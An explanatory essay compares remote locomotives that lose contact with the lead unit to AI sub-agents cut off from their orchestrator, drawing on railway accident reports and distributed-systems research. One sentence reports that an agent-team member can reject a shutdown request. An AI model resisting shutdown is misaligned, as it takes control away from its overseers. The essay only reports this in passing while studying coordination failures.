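# When remote locomotives lose the lead unit: what the failure implies for AI sub-agents cut off from their orchestrator

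## What do remote locomotives and AI sub-agents have in common?

Distributed power means placing locomotives at several points in a freight train and controlling them all from the front one. The driver sits in this lead unit. The locomotives further back, called remote units, follow the driver's commands, sent by radio or, on some trains, by cable. Railways have run trains this way since the 1960s. More recently, AI developers have adopted a similar layout, in which one program, the orchestrator, divides a job among several AI agents and collects the results. In both arrangements, a machine acts on commands from elsewhere, and the connection can fail while the machine keeps running.

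### Why long trains carry locomotives in the middle

When all the locomotives are at the front, the first car bears the pull of the whole train behind it. When the locomotives brake, the whole train pushes against it. These forces between cars, called in-train forces, grow with the train's length and weight. According to the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024), the pull in a long and heavy enough train can approach the most its couplers can hold. Moving some locomotives to the middle or rear spreads the load, so a long train behaves more like a few shorter ones. Newer radio equipment allows remote units at up to four places in a train.

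The driver mainly uses three controls. The throttle sets how hard the locomotives pull. The dynamic brake slows the train by using the locomotives' electric motors as generators, which resist the turning of the wheels. Resistors turn the current into heat. This braking causes little wear because nothing rubs, but it acts only at the locomotives and fades below about 9 miles an hour. The air brake presses shoes against the wheels of every car, and railways still depend on it for steep grades, low speeds and emergencies.

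Remote units can copy the lead unit, or the driver can set them separately. On rolling ground, crews often let the remote units push while the lead unit idles or brakes, which keeps the cars bunched together. Remote units may not use the dynamic brake while the lead unit is pulling, because the opposing forces would stretch the train.

### The brake pipe's two functions

The air brake depends on the brake pipe, an air line that runs the length of the train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder (R19C0015)* (2022) describes how the pipe both supplies air and carries signals. Compressors on the locomotives fill it to about 90 pounds per square inch, and that air charges storage tanks on each car. When the driver lowers the pressure in the pipe, a valve on each car lets air from the car's own tank into its brake cylinder. When the driver raises the pressure, the valve releases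 the brake and the tank refills. Because each car already stores the air that applies its brakes, the pipe only has to carry the signal to brake.

A controlled drop in pressure gives a service application, which the driver can strengthen in stages but can only release completely. Letting the air out as fast as possible gives an emergency application. Each car then also draws on a second tank, so the brakes come on harder, and nobody can stop the pressure falling once it starts. A broken pipe also lets the air out and triggers an emergency application, so if a coupler snaps and the train parts, both halves brake. The Railway Association of Canada's *Railway Freight and Passenger Train Brake Inspection and Safety Rules* (2017) call an unbroken path of this kind "continuity", defined as the ability to transmit a signal between the leading locomotive and the rear of the train.

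The brake pipe carries signals much more slowly than radio. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the pressure drop in an emergency application travels at 900 to 950 feet per second, so in a two-mile train it reaches the last car eleven or twelve seconds after the first. Until then, the rear cars roll freely into front cars that have begun to brake. Remote units shorten the delay because they can let air out of the pipe at their own position when they receive a radio order. They also have two connections to the front of the train, a radio link that carries detailed settings and the pipe, which carries little more than "brake" and "release".

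### An orchestrator and its sub-agents

A current AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running a search, changing a file or sending a message. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an orchestrator as a hub with spokes. The orchestrator holds the main task, splits it, assigns the pieces to sub-agents on the spokes and merges their results. The sub-agents generally have no view of the whole.

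Suppose a company has changed the cancellation terms in some of its customer contracts, and an orchestrator gives the work to three sub-agents. The first searches the company's documents for contracts that contain the old clause. The second enters the new terms on each affected account in the customer database. The third sends notices to the customers. The search changes nothing and can run twice without harm. The database edits change data that other people and programs also use. A notice can't be recalled once it has reached a customer, so the company can only send a correction.

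Products on the market work much like this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, each sub-agent has its own tools, permissions and working memory, runs in the background by default, and returns only a summary. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites the Chinese company Moonshot's figures of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for its Kimi K2.6 system. Zhang splits an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a sub-agent, which one to give the work to, how to communicate, how to combine results, and when to stop. Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method aimed explicitly at the stopping decision in a curated pool of 84 works.

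### Four ways to lose contact

Suppose the company's lawyer spots an error in the new terms halfway through the job, and at about the same time the sub-agents stop receiving messages. At least four things may have happened.

The link may be down while both ends still work. The orchestrator gets the lawyer's correction and sends an order to hold the notices, but the order never arrives. The third sub-agent is now working from a stale instruction, meaning one that its giver would have changed or withdrawn if contact had held. On trains, tunnels and rough terrain have long interfered with the radio between lead and remote units, according to the National Academies, and the locomotives at both ends may still be working when this happens.

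The orchestrator may instead have crashed, in which case nobody will correct the notices or collect the results. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a paper on how agents can share data safely, lists what an orchestrator typically maintains: the plan, the dependencies between tasks, the status of each task and the signals that mark completion. Unless a copy exists elsewhere, the record of how the three parts fitted together is lost in the crash. The database remains, along with whatever the second sub-agent has written there.

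In the third case, the orchestrator is just slow. It may be overloaded, or waiting for a long answer of its own, and the order to hold the notices will come in ten minutes. Even this case, which sounds like the mildest of the four, can do damage if someone mistakes the silence for a crash and starts a second agent on the same database edits while the first is still working.

The fourth possibility is that another coordinator has taken over. Software can make that change in moments, and an agent that is busy at the time may miss it. *S-Bus* (2026), which presents a system for agents that work on shared data, includes an experiment on this situation. One agent reads a piece of data from the coordinating server. The experimenters kill that server and wait while the remaining servers elect a new leader. A second agent then updates the data, and the first tries to save a change based on the version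 it read earlier. The new leader should reject the change, but in the original design it could not, because the record of who had read what was stored only on the dead server. The experiment tests a repair that copies the record to all the servers. An old coordinator can also come back. The textbook chapter *The Trouble with Distributed Systems* warns that a paused machine may resume without detecting the pause, so a paused orchestrator could resume issuing orders alongside its successor.

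### Why silence does not reveal the cause

The sub-agent receives no messages in any of the four cases, so it cannot tell them apart. Suppose the orchestrator crashes at noon one day, and on another day it stays healthy but every message it sends after noon takes two hours to arrive. At one o'clock the database editor has received exactly the same messages on both days, so its rules will make it either stop on both days or keep working on both. The messages would also be the same if the link had been cut, or if a new coordinator had taken over but not yet made contact. A more capable sub-agent would have the same problem, because it would still lack the information needed to distinguish the cases.

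*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) considers a group of programs that must agree on one of two values when messages may take any length of time and the programs have no synchronized clocks. It proves that no protocol can guarantee a decision if even one program may stop without warning. The proof finds a starting position from which either value is still possible, then shows that some order of message deliveries always keeps both possible, so the group may never decide. The result assumes that nothing in the system can detect that a program has died, so a dead program looks the same as a very slow one. The paper states explicitly that the result does not rule out practical solutions. Such solutions need something extra, usually a clock.

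A receiver with a clock can use a time-out. If nothing arrives for a set number of seconds, it assumes the sender has failed, though it can only suspect this. Chandra and Toueg's 1996 paper, *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, builds its theory on such suspicions. In their scheme, every program regularly sends an "I am alive" message, now commonly called a heartbeat. A program that doesn't receive one in time adds the sender to a list of suspects. If the heartbeat arrives late, the program takes the sender off the list and waits longer next time. A wrong suspicion may slow the system, they say, but should never make it behave incorrectly. They also mention an older system, Isis, which forced any suspected program to crash, so that the suspicion became true. Agent systems now use heartbeats too. In *HearthNet* (2026), a design for smart homes, the root agent marks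 another agent as unresponsive after two missed heartbeats, whether or not that agent has actually failed.

A remote unit is somewhat better off than a sub-agent because it can also check the pressure in the brake pipe. If the radio is dead and the pressure drops, the train is braking, whatever has happened at the front. But remote units also feed air into the pipe, so full pressure doesn't guarantee that a driver is there and in command.

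### How far the comparison goes

Remote locomotives and AI sub-agents seem exactly alike in three ways. The driver and the orchestrator both delegate the action along with the means to carry it out. A remote unit has its own motors and compressor, and a sub-agent has its own tools and permissions, so both can still act when the orders stop.

Orders also arrive late in both cases. The brake signal takes eleven seconds to reach the rear car. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a system for running agents in a hierarchy, messages between agents wait in a queue until the recipient is next active. An order to hold the notices could still be in such a queue while the notices went out.

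In both cases, several actors also work on one object. Locomotives share a train, and the sub-agents in the example share a customer database. Damage comes from actions that are each reasonable but conflict with one another. Railways deal with this partly by ruling out bad combinations in advance, such as the lead unit pulling while the remote units brake. For software, *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) similarly recommends letting read-only work run in parallel but resolving conflicting changes where they reach the shared system. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* is more cautious and advises against using a team of agents at all where several would edit the same file.

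The comparison is weaker for couplers, because nothing similar joins the three sub-agents. Steel couplers connect a remote unit to the rest of the train, so a mismatch between them produces force within seconds. On a test run with 228 cars, US regulators measured peaks of about 400,000 pounds at the couplers, and the National Academies note that in-train forces as low as 135,000 pounds have occasionally been the main cause of a derailment. The document search, by contrast, can halt mid-sentence without disturbing the other two sub-agents. That makes a sudden stop seem less harmful for software than for trains. But the missing coupling also creates a problem, because the third sub-agent can keep sending notices long after the second has quit, whereas the rest of a train has to stop when the front does.

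The other doubt is whether orders work the same way in both systems. A brake valve always responds to a fall in pressure in the same way, whereas a language model has to interpret its instructions. Reid and colleagues report that an agent may act differently under identical conditions, react strongly to small changes of wording, and lose track of early instructions during a long task. Meaning is also lost as work passes between agents, and Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* likens repeated handoffs to a game of telephone. In Anthropic's agent teams, a team member can even reject a shutdown request and give a reason. But a sub-agent left on its own might conceivably reread a contract and notice that the new terms look wrong, which a brake valve can't do.

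When a train's brake pipe breaks, every car brakes as hard as it can, whatever caused the break. It is an open question whether a sub-agent should likewise always stop immediately when its orchestrator stops sending messages.

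## What do remote locomotives do when the radio link fails?

When remote locomotives lose radio contact with the lead unit, they carry on with the last order they received, so the train usually doesn't stop. A broken brake pipe does stop a train, and trains linked by a control cable apply the emergency brake at once if they lose contact.

*Next Generation Distributed Power*, by Franco, Hausmann and Nazareth, confirms that remote units using LOCOTROL continue the last function commanded when contact breaks off, while the lead unit's screen goes on showing their last known status. LOCOTROL is a radio system that runs on over 21,000 locomotives in 17 countries, and all three writers manage the product at Wabtec, which makes it. According to the paper, dead zones, where no signal gets through, can add up to hundreds of minutes on a single run. Wabtec sells a remedy for dead zones, so it has a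 reason to make them sound bad. But even a tenth of that figure would mean a lot of emergency stops if every lost signal caused one, many of them in tunnels or on mountain grades.

### Holding the last order

The lead unit checks the link with regular messages, like heartbeats in software. Smith (2011), who developed the system for General Electric, then the seller of LOCOTROL, gives typical timings in *Method and Apparatus for Distributed Power Train Control*. The lead unit sends a message about every 20 seconds, and each remote unit replies in about two seconds. If a reply is missing, a yellow light comes on in the driver's cab and the lead unit repeats the message every two or three seconds. After about 45 seconds without a full set of replies, the light turns red and the system treats the loss as lasting. US operating rules from 2010 shorten the wait to ten seconds if the driver has just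 applied the air brakes, presumably because a missed brake order matters more than a missed routine check.

From then on, the remote unit follows its last order until radio contact returns, the air in the brake pipe shows that the driver has applied or released the brakes, or a timer runs out, typically after about 90 minutes. The 2010 rules set the same limit. When the timer runs out, the throttle or dynamic brake falls to idle, one step every three seconds, and the unit closes the valve that connects it to the brake pipe.

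The ninety-minute timer is a weak protection against an outdated throttle setting, because a train moving at 25 miles an hour covers more than 37 miles in that time, enough to climb a mountain and start down the other side. The main protection is the brake pipe, a second channel through which the driver can deliver an order without relying on the main link.

Under the 2010 rules, a remote unit may hold its last order only while its brake valve is open. If the valve was already closed when the radio failed, the unit drops to idle as soon as the 45 seconds have passed. This is probably because the unit detects braking by measuring the air flowing through that valve, so with the valve closed and the radio down, it could not tell that the driver was braking. Railways therefore let a remote unit run without radio orders only while the driver can still signal it through the brake pipe.

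### How a remote unit detects braking

*Adaptive brake valve cutout scheme during distributed power communication loss* (Smith, Kiss and Palanti, 2004) explains how the brake pipe carries brake commands. Each locomotive has a tank, the equalizing reservoir, whose pressure is the target for the pipe. A relay valve compares the two pressures and feeds compressed air into the pipe if its pressure is lower than the tank's, or lets air out if it is higher. To brake, the driver lowers the pressure in the lead unit's tank, and the pressure in the pipe falls to match.

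Brake pipes leak, so the remote units constantly top them up with air. A brake order sent by radio makes each remote unit lower the pressure in its own tank too, but if the radio fails, that tank stays at full pressure. When the driver lets air out of the pipe at the front, the pressure falls along the train, and the remote unit pumps air back in as it would for a leak, working against the driver's brakes until something stops it.

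That flow of air also reveals when the driver brakes, because a brake application draws much more air than a leak normally does. LOCOTROL measures the flow from the remote unit's air supply into the pipe and registers a brake application when the flow passes a set rate. If the radio link is down at the time, the remote unit closes its brake valve, which stops it from refilling the pipe, and reduces its throttle to idle. An older patent, *Railroad communication system*, calls this combination "idle down".

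Neither sign is enough alone. A dead radio with normal air flow only means that the driver's last order stands, and a high flow with a working radio could have an innocent cause. The possible responses are:

| Radio link | Air flow into the pipe | What the remote unit does |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Normal | Follows the lead unit's orders |
| Working | Unexpectedly high | Sends a test message, and continues if the lead unit replies |
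| Lost | Normal | Holds its last order, typically for up to about 90 minutes |
| Lost | High | Goes to idle and closes its brake valve |

The second row includes a test message because air flow can be misleading. Smith and colleagues mention that it can change when compressors switch on and off, or when hoses stretch on a curve and leak more. Earlier equipment was worse because its mechanical switch tripped at almost any rapid change in flow. *Railroad communication system* gives the example of a train leaving the yard on a very cold morning, when the cold and the movement strain the pipe's fittings and a brief puff of air could make a remote unit idle down unnecessarily.

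Designers could avoid all this by closing the remote unit's brake valve whenever the radio fails, which Smith and colleagues describe as an existing technique. The remote unit then can't refill the pipe by mistake, but it also can't replace leaked air or help the driver release the brakes. LOCOTROL preserves those functions by keeping the valve open until the flow indicates braking, but this makes it depend on a sensor.

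A sensor that ignores small leaks can also miss gentle braking, so the 2010 rules require a large pressure drop during a radio loss. The driver has to lower the pipe pressure by 20 pounds per square inch at once, compared with about seven for the lightest ordinary brake application. If the brakes are already on, the driver has to lower it by another 20. The driver can use this second channel to make the remote unit stop pushing, but only by braking the whole train fairly hard, and cannot use it to request half throttle.

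### A train crossing a summit

Suppose a train a mile and a half long is climbing a mountain, with a remote unit a mile behind the lead unit. Both are at full throttle, and each can pull, push or brake with 100,000 pounds of force. Near the top, the front of the train enters a rock cutting and the radio link fails.

At first this does no harm, because most of the cars are still climbing and need the push. After 45 seconds the driver gets a red light and a chime. The screen still correctly shows the remote unit at full throttle.

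Then the lead unit passes the summit, and the driver closes the throttle and applies the dynamic brake. With a working link, the driver would also reduce the remote unit's power as it neared the top, but the remote unit can no longer receive that order. While the summit lies between the two locomotives, gravity pulls the front cars forward and the rear cars back, which stretches the train and partly offsets the squeeze between the locomotives.

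This relief ends once the remote unit and the cars behind it are over the top. On an even downhill slope, the lead unit then holds back with 100,000 pounds of force while the remote unit pushes with the same force, so all the cars between them are squeezed with about 100,000 pounds. Two such locomotives at each position would double that. The more immediate problem is that the braking and pushing forces cancel, so the train gains speed even though the driver is using the full dynamic brake.

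So the driver applies the air brake by dropping the brake pipe pressure from 90 to 70 pounds per square inch. Smith (2013) says in *Adaptive Brake Scheme During a Distributed Power Communication Loss* that such a drop reaches a remote unit in two to three seconds. That looks optimistic for a unit a mile away, because even the signal for an emergency brake application takes nearly six seconds to travel that far.

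When the pressure drop reaches the remote unit, its tank is still at 90, so air flows from its supply into the pipe. The flow sensor detects braking, and a test message over the failed radio link gets no reply. The throttle then steps down one position every three seconds, going from the eighth position to idle in 24 seconds. Meanwhile, the brake valve closes.

The remote unit now adds only weight to the train. All 100,000 pounds of the lead unit's force holds the train back. If the train's weight is spread evenly, and ignoring the air brakes, the squeeze at the remote unit falls to about 33,000 pounds, because only the last third of the train is pushing forward against it.

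When a remote unit has to stop pushing, the equipment steps its power down slowly to give the cars time to settle. According to the 2010 rules, a remote unit that loses power while working hard on a climb can cause a severe run-out of slack, in which the gaps between cars open one after another in a series of jerks, and the train can part.

### When the brake valve fails to close

The scheme depends on the remote unit's brake valve closing on command. If the valve jams, or one of the smaller valves that operate it fails, the remote unit keeps pumping air into the pipe while the driver lets air out at the front. The front cars brake hard, while the cars behind the remote unit may brake barely or not at all. Smith and colleagues explain that the rear of the train can then run into the front and derail it.

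The remedy works even if the faulty valve stays open. If air is still flowing after the valve is told to close, the remote unit's controller lets a little air out of its equalizing reservoir, checks the flow again, and repeats until the flow stops. The flow stops when the reservoir and the pipe are at the same pressure, because the relay valve then has no difference to correct, even though the path is open. If the driver brakes harder, the pipe pressure falls again, air starts to flow, and the controller lowers the reservoir pressure to match.

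The patent also describes variations in which the controller can empty the tank completely or the whole train can go into emergency braking. The remote unit also reports the fault to the lead unit, immediately if it can and otherwise when the radio returns. In the most elaborate version, the remote unit goes to idle and lowers its tank to the pressure of a light brake application. It then lowers the tank pressure further as the pipe pressure falls, which helps to spread the braking, and closes its valve only after about a minute without flow. General Electric's engineers had worked out this design by 2004, but the patent doesn't show how many locomotives use it.

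Even when the valve closes properly, the lead unit has to empty the whole pipe by itself, so the front of the train brakes fully well before the rear does. Smith's 2013 patent addresses this by having the remote unit also let air out when its sensor registers a drop in pressure. The remote unit can't determine how hard the driver means to brake, so it lowers the pressure by a preset amount, such as 10 to 12 pounds per square inch.

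Smith gives figures for trains with a type of international standard brake that runs at 70 pounds per square inch and brakes fully at 50. If the driver brakes fully during a radio loss, the pressure falls to 50 at the lead unit and to between 58 and 60 at the remote unit. That is a difference of 8 to 10 pounds, compared with 13 to 20 without the scheme. If the driver asks for only a light application of seven pounds, the lead unit overrides the request and lowers the pressure by the same fixed amount as the remote unit. The train brakes harder than the driver wanted, but both parts brake about equally because the designers gave both locomotives the same default in advance.

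### Stopping the lead unit from pulling against the remote units

In the summit example, the lead unit brakes while the remote unit pushes. According to Smith's 2011 application, this is tolerable when the train is moving forward, because cars can withstand large pushing forces. The system raises no alarm, and the remote unit keeps following its last order. It is more dangerous for the lead unit to pull while the remote unit brakes.

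Suppose all the locomotives are using their dynamic brakes on a long descent when the radio fails. At the bottom, the driver opens the throttle to keep the train moving. The lead unit pulls forward, but the remote units keep braking because that was the last command they received. This strains the couplers between them, and the train may break apart.

With a working link, the lead unit can detect this combination and order the remote units to idle. Without one, the driver can control only the lead unit, so Smith's system restricts that unit instead. It compares the remote units' last known state with the driver's actions. If the driver opens the throttle when the remote units were last known to be braking, the system sounds an alarm, logs the event, and displays an instruction to set the lead unit to idle. In a stricter version, an interlock blocks the throttle regardless of the handle's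 position.

When the train is reversing, the lead unit is at the back, so the dangerous combination is also reversed. If the remote units are pulling and the driver applies the lead unit's dynamic brake, the train stretches. The strict version then disables that brake, even though a driver who applies it probably wants to slow down. The milder version prompts the driver to idle the lead unit, which ends the stretching but also loses that unit's braking.

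In principle, drivers don't need the alarms, because the screen shows the last known state of every remote unit and standard procedure is to check it before opening the throttle. Smith argues for them on the grounds that drivers forget to look, don't appreciate the danger, or haven't noticed that the link is down.

The lockout also shows an advantage of holding the last order: the remote unit stays predictable. The lead unit can act on old information because the remote unit follows a simple rule. If remote units adjusted their own throttles to suit the terrain, they might handle the summit better, but the driver would no longer know what they were doing. Even with this rule, the screen can be wrong, because under the 2010 rules it keeps showing the status from the moment of failure. A remote unit that has since idled down may still appear to be pushing.

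### Running without the radio and getting it back

Under the 2010 rules, a driver who loses the link should keep the train moving, if possible, to a place where the signal might improve. Most losses happen in places like tunnels, where a stopped train would still have no signal. The rules are stricter when the remote unit is at the very end of the train and there is no separate device there to vent the brake pipe. If the crew loses contact with that unit for more than five minutes, they must treat it as an equipment failure en route.

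A remote unit that has idled down stays idle after the radio link returns until the driver sets it to normal mode over the radio, which restores the throttle and dynamic brake. To return the unit fully to service, the driver also has to reconnect it to the brake pipe by lowering the pipe pressure by at least ten pounds per square inch, waiting for the air to stop escaping, and releasing the brakes. The unit's valve opens when the pressure rises by at least four pounds per square inch.

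If the radio link doesn't return, the crew can haul the remote unit like a freight car, controlling its brakes through the brake pipe alone. They confirm that the loss is continuous, make an emergency application, wait at least a minute and release the brakes, checking that the remote unit's brakes release too. Then they test the brakes by applying and releasing them again. If the terrain prevents anyone from reaching the unit to check it, the train may move only as far as the test requires, at no more than five miles an hour.

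The brake pipe also helps confirm, before departure, that the radio has linked the right locomotives. Many trains may share a radio frequency, so a remote unit could in theory obey the wrong driver. In *Railroad communication system*, the lead and remote units exchange unique identifying codes before they link up, and each later message carries the sender's code. The system also restricts control of the remote unit until it has used the brake pipe to confirm that the two locomotives are in the same train. This check works because a locomotive in another train isn't connected to the same pipe, even though it might send a plausible radio message.

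All these safeguards depend on an open pipe between the lead and remote units. The 2010 rules require drivers to make sure the pipe is unobstructed, and to run a check just before moving off whenever the train has stood for any length of time or someone may have tampered with the pipe.

### When the pipe and the radio failed together

On the evening of October 4, 2018, a Union Pacific freight train ran away down Sherman Hill in Wyoming and hit another train near Granite Canyon. The runaway had three locomotives at the front and no remote units, so it had no distributed-power link. It did have two ways to apply the brakes at the rear, and both failed in the same emergency. One was the brake pipe, and the other was an end-of-train device, a box on the last car with a valve that lets air out of the pipe when it receives a radio signal from the front.

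According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Report HQ-2018-1301* (2021), the train had 105 cars and weighed 12,417 tons, not counting the locomotives. It passed the summit at about 7:10 p.m., and the driver controlled the descent with the dynamic brake before adding a light air brake application at about 7:19. When that didn't hold the train, the driver increased the braking in steps to a full service application, but the speed still rose from 19 to 28 miles an hour. The driver made an emergency application at 7:35. The train ran almost four more miles and struck the rear of the other train at 7:40, at 55 miles an hour. Both crew members on the striking train died. The other train, which did have a remote unit in the middle, had stopped after the dispatcher's warning, and its crew had got clear.

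At the time of the emergency application, the pressure in the pipe was zero at the front and 75 pounds per square inch at the rear, so something was blocking the air in between. The Federal Railroad Administration suspected a kinked hose. Earlier in the trip, the lead locomotive had recorded an air flow of about 24 cubic feet a minute when the train was stretched and zero when the cars were bunched, as they are when the locomotives brake on a descent. (The recorder shows any flow under 20 as zero.) A hose that kinks only when the cars bunch up could pass a brake test on a standing train and then close on a downhill grade. The low reading would also be easy to overlook, because a blocked pipe and a pipe with few leaks both draw less air from the locomotive.

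The radio signal didn't get through either. Investigators tested the device on the last car and the one it communicates with in the cab, and both worked as designed. The terrain had probably blocked the signal. Union Pacific's records for ten months showed 378 communication failures on that stretch of line, 25 of them at the same spot, but the company didn't know about the problem. The regulations required a warning to the crew only after contact had been lost for 16 minutes and 30 seconds, so most gaps ended without anyone learning of them.

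The equipment checked emergency orders more quickly, and the cab displayed a communication failure after 15 seconds without a reply. The equipment kept repeating the order for another minute and 45 seconds, then stopped. For about three minutes after that, the train was still running away and the equipment sent no order to open the rear valve. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's simulation, a successful emergency application from the rear would have stopped the train about 3.5 miles short of the collision.

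The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated and agreed that both paths had failed. It named the restricted air flow and the end-of-train device's failure to respond together as the probable cause, the magazine Trains reported in January 2021. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) called the blocked pipe the probable cause and the lost signal a contributing factor. The board put the blockage between the ninth and tenth cars, while the FRA put it between the 19th and 20th, where its simulation almost exactly matched the actual speed at impact. The board thought brake tests that were overdue would probably have revealed the defects, but the FRA concluded that the overdue tests made no difference. These disagreements don't change the main finding, because the collision occurred in every FRA simulation, with the blockage anywhere from position 10 to position 23.

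On Sherman Hill, the same descent appears to have contributed to the failure of both the air hose and the radio link. It bunched the cars, which may have closed the hose, and its curves and slopes blocked the signal. A designer might reasonably expect the two to fail independently, because air hoses and radio waves seem to have little in common.

If the radio link failed, a remote unit behind such a blockage could detect braking only through the brake pipe. When the driver at the front tried to stop, the drop in pressure would end at the kink. The air flow would look normal, so the remote unit would keep pushing at its last throttle setting. It would also keep the pipe behind the kink fully charged, which would hold the rear cars' brakes off. This could happen even if every part of the equipment followed its rules.

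### Adding more radio paths

After the collision, Union Pacific installed 26 radio repeaters on Sherman Hill so that trains would have continuous contact between front and rear. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended checking the link more often and repeating emergency orders until the rear device acknowledges them or the brake pressure falls, which would remove the two-minute cutoff. Stronger transmitters alone had not solved the problem. In 2010, eight years before the accident, US regulators had raised the power limit for end-of-train devices from two watts to eight, according to the National Academies.

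LOCOTROL XA, the latest version of LOCOTROL, gives messages more ways to get through. Franco and colleagues write that a second receiving radio helps to cut communication losses by half. When the ordinary radio fails, messages between the locomotives can travel over the network that US railways use for Positive Train Control, a safety system that can stop a train automatically. This network can use a different radio band, cell phone signal or Wi-Fi. Equipment in the middle of the train can also relay messages between the front and the end-of-train device.

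These figures come from a manufacturer, but they suggest a real improvement. With more radio paths, a remote unit is less likely to need its rules for running alone. It still needs the brake pipe, because a deep tunnel without repeaters could block every radio path. And if a run now has 200 minutes of dead zones, halving the losses would still leave the remote units without radio orders for 100 minutes, minus any time the backup network can cover.

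## What happens when the control cable fails, and why did a stopped train run away?

A control cable has no dead zones, so if a cable-linked train loses contact, something has probably broken. The whole train then brakes as hard as it can. This happened on November 5, 2018, to M02712, an iron ore train run by the mining company BHP in Western Australia. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), the train stopped safely on a hill. An hour later most of its brakes released, and it ran away with nobody on board.

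### One cable for power and orders

Electronically controlled brakes still work by compressed air, but the command to brake travels by wire. APTA's *ECP Passenger Cable-Based Braking System* (2017), a US standard for passenger trains, describes a two-conductor cable that runs the length of the train and carries messages and, potentially, power. On BHP's trains the cable supplies 230 volts. A small computer on each car, called a car control device, has its own battery and operates an electric valve on the brake.

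The lead unit sends brake orders as percentages. Zero releases the brakes, 10 is the lightest application, 100 is a full service application and 120 is an emergency application. The lead unit also sends a regular heartbeat message, called a beacon, that includes the brake mode. A monitor on the last car sends its own beacon, so the lead unit can check that the cable is intact from end to end. Remote units get their throttle and brake orders through the same cable.

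Because every car gets the order at once, the front and rear of the train brake together, which reduces in-train forces and shortens the stopping distance. The brake pipe no longer has to carry the order, so it can stay full and keep refilling the air tanks on the cars. But a full pipe releases ordinary air brakes, and BHP's cars still had the valves for those. BHP had added the electronic brakes to the ordinary ones, rather than replacing them, so that a train with a cable fault could switch to air brakes and continue.

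BHP's equipment followed S-4200, a standard that the Association of American Railroads adopted in 1999. US regulations, as reproduced by FindLaw, normally require freight trains with electronically controlled brakes to meet at least this standard. According to FRA's *Electronically Controlled Pneumatic Brake Systems* (2008), the agency paid for a formal study in 1999 of how brakes built to the association's standards could fail. BHP began combining such brakes with its own equipment 12 years after that study.

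### How the train reacts to a break

When the cable breaks, the lead unit stops receiving the beacon from the last car. It then orders 120% braking, cuts the locomotives' power and locks the order for at least two minutes. After that, the driver can cancel it only once the fault is fixed.

That order reaches only the cars ahead of the break. Behind it, the car control devices and remote units no longer receive the lead unit's beacon. Each broadcasts an exception message, a report that something is wrong, along its own section of the cable. Any device that receives more than one such message within five seconds applies its emergency brake on its own. A remote unit on a radio link, by contrast, would normally have kept following its last order.

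The system presumably requires more than one message so that a single faulty receiver can't stop the train. The messages confirm that several devices have lost the beacon, but not whether the cable has parted or the lead unit has failed. The devices don't need to distinguish between these failures because they brake in both cases.

When BHP's electronic system triggered an emergency by itself, the brake pipe stayed full, at about 87 pounds per square inch, whereas an ordinary emergency application empties it. The driver could empty the pipe by moving the brake handle to the emergency position, which also sent a 120% braking command through the cable.

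### The night of the runaway

M02712 had two locomotives at the front, followed by 134 cars, two remote units and another 134 cars. It weighed about 42,500 tonnes, was almost 1.8 miles long, and had one driver. At 3:37 a.m. it was going downhill at 60 kilometers an hour (37 miles an hour) with the dynamic brake at full strength, and the driver was starting to apply the train brakes moderately as well.

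At about 3:38 a cable connector separated near the tenth car as the train passed over a level crossing. Both parts of the train braked, and it had stopped by 3:40. The slope there was 1.5%, the steepest on that part of the line, and gravity pulled the train downhill with a force of about 1.4 million pounds.

The connector was probably one of 12 that BHP had begun testing four days earlier, all of them near the front of this train. BHP wanted to replace its existing connectors because their faults kept stopping trains. When BHP ended the test, it suggested that one of the new cables might have hung too low under a loaded car and hit the crossing. The ATSB could not establish exactly how the connector came apart. Because the break was near the front, it cut off almost the whole train.

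The driver reported the emergency by radio. The controller stopped traffic on the neighboring track, sent a maintenance crew to help, and told the driver to set the handbrakes on all 268 cars, which has to be done one car at a time. The driver applied the lead locomotives' own brakes, set the controls to guard against rolling, and left the cab at about 3:53. The steep bank of stones under the track made it slow to walk beside the train in the dark.

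The maintenance crew arrived at 4:22 and began applying handbrakes to the wrong train. An empty train had stopped on the neighboring track because of the signals protecting M02712, and the crew mistook it for M02712.

At 4:38 the driver heard air escaping from the brakes and soon felt the train lurch. By then the driver had worked through roughly 110 cars in 45 minutes, all but the last 20 or 30 of the front half. At that pace one person would have needed nearly two hours to do the whole train. The ATSB found that there would not have been enough time even if the crew had gone to the right train.

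The train began to roll at about 4:40. The driver slipped on the stones, which knocked the radio off its channel, and couldn't report the runaway until 4:46. Another driver had already seen the train pass at about 50 kilometers an hour with some of its brakes dragging. It reached 162 kilometers an hour (about 100 miles an hour). It slowed on a later climb, where controllers had expected it to stop, then sped up again on the next descent.

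At 5:20 the controllers set the track switches to send the train across to the neighboring track, knowing it would derail at that speed. It reached the switches about six minutes later at 144 kilometers an hour, after running 91 kilometers (57 miles). The derailment destroyed both remote units, 245 cars and two kilometers of track. Nobody was hurt. The train had passed under two bridges carrying another company's railway, and BHP had not warned that company.

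### Why the brakes released after an hour

The break had cut the power as well as the messages, so the car control devices were running on their batteries. Under S-4200, a device shuts down one hour after losing both the cable's power and the lead unit's beacon, and control of the brake then passes to the car's ordinary air valve. The pipe was still full, so these valves released the brakes.

The devices on the ten or so cars ahead of the break had also lost power, but they could still receive the beacon.

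| | About 10 cars ahead of the break | About 258 cars behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Power from the cable | Off | Off |
| Lead unit's beacon | Received | Lost |
| Electronic brake | Holds until the battery runs down | Holds for one hour |
| Air brake after that, with the pipe full | Releases | Releases |
| Air brake after that, with the pipe emptied | Holds | Holds |

A broken brake pipe stops a train, but the electronic brake on these cars needed power to stay on. After long enough without power, the cars switched to the air brake, which was safe only if someone had emptied the brake pipe.

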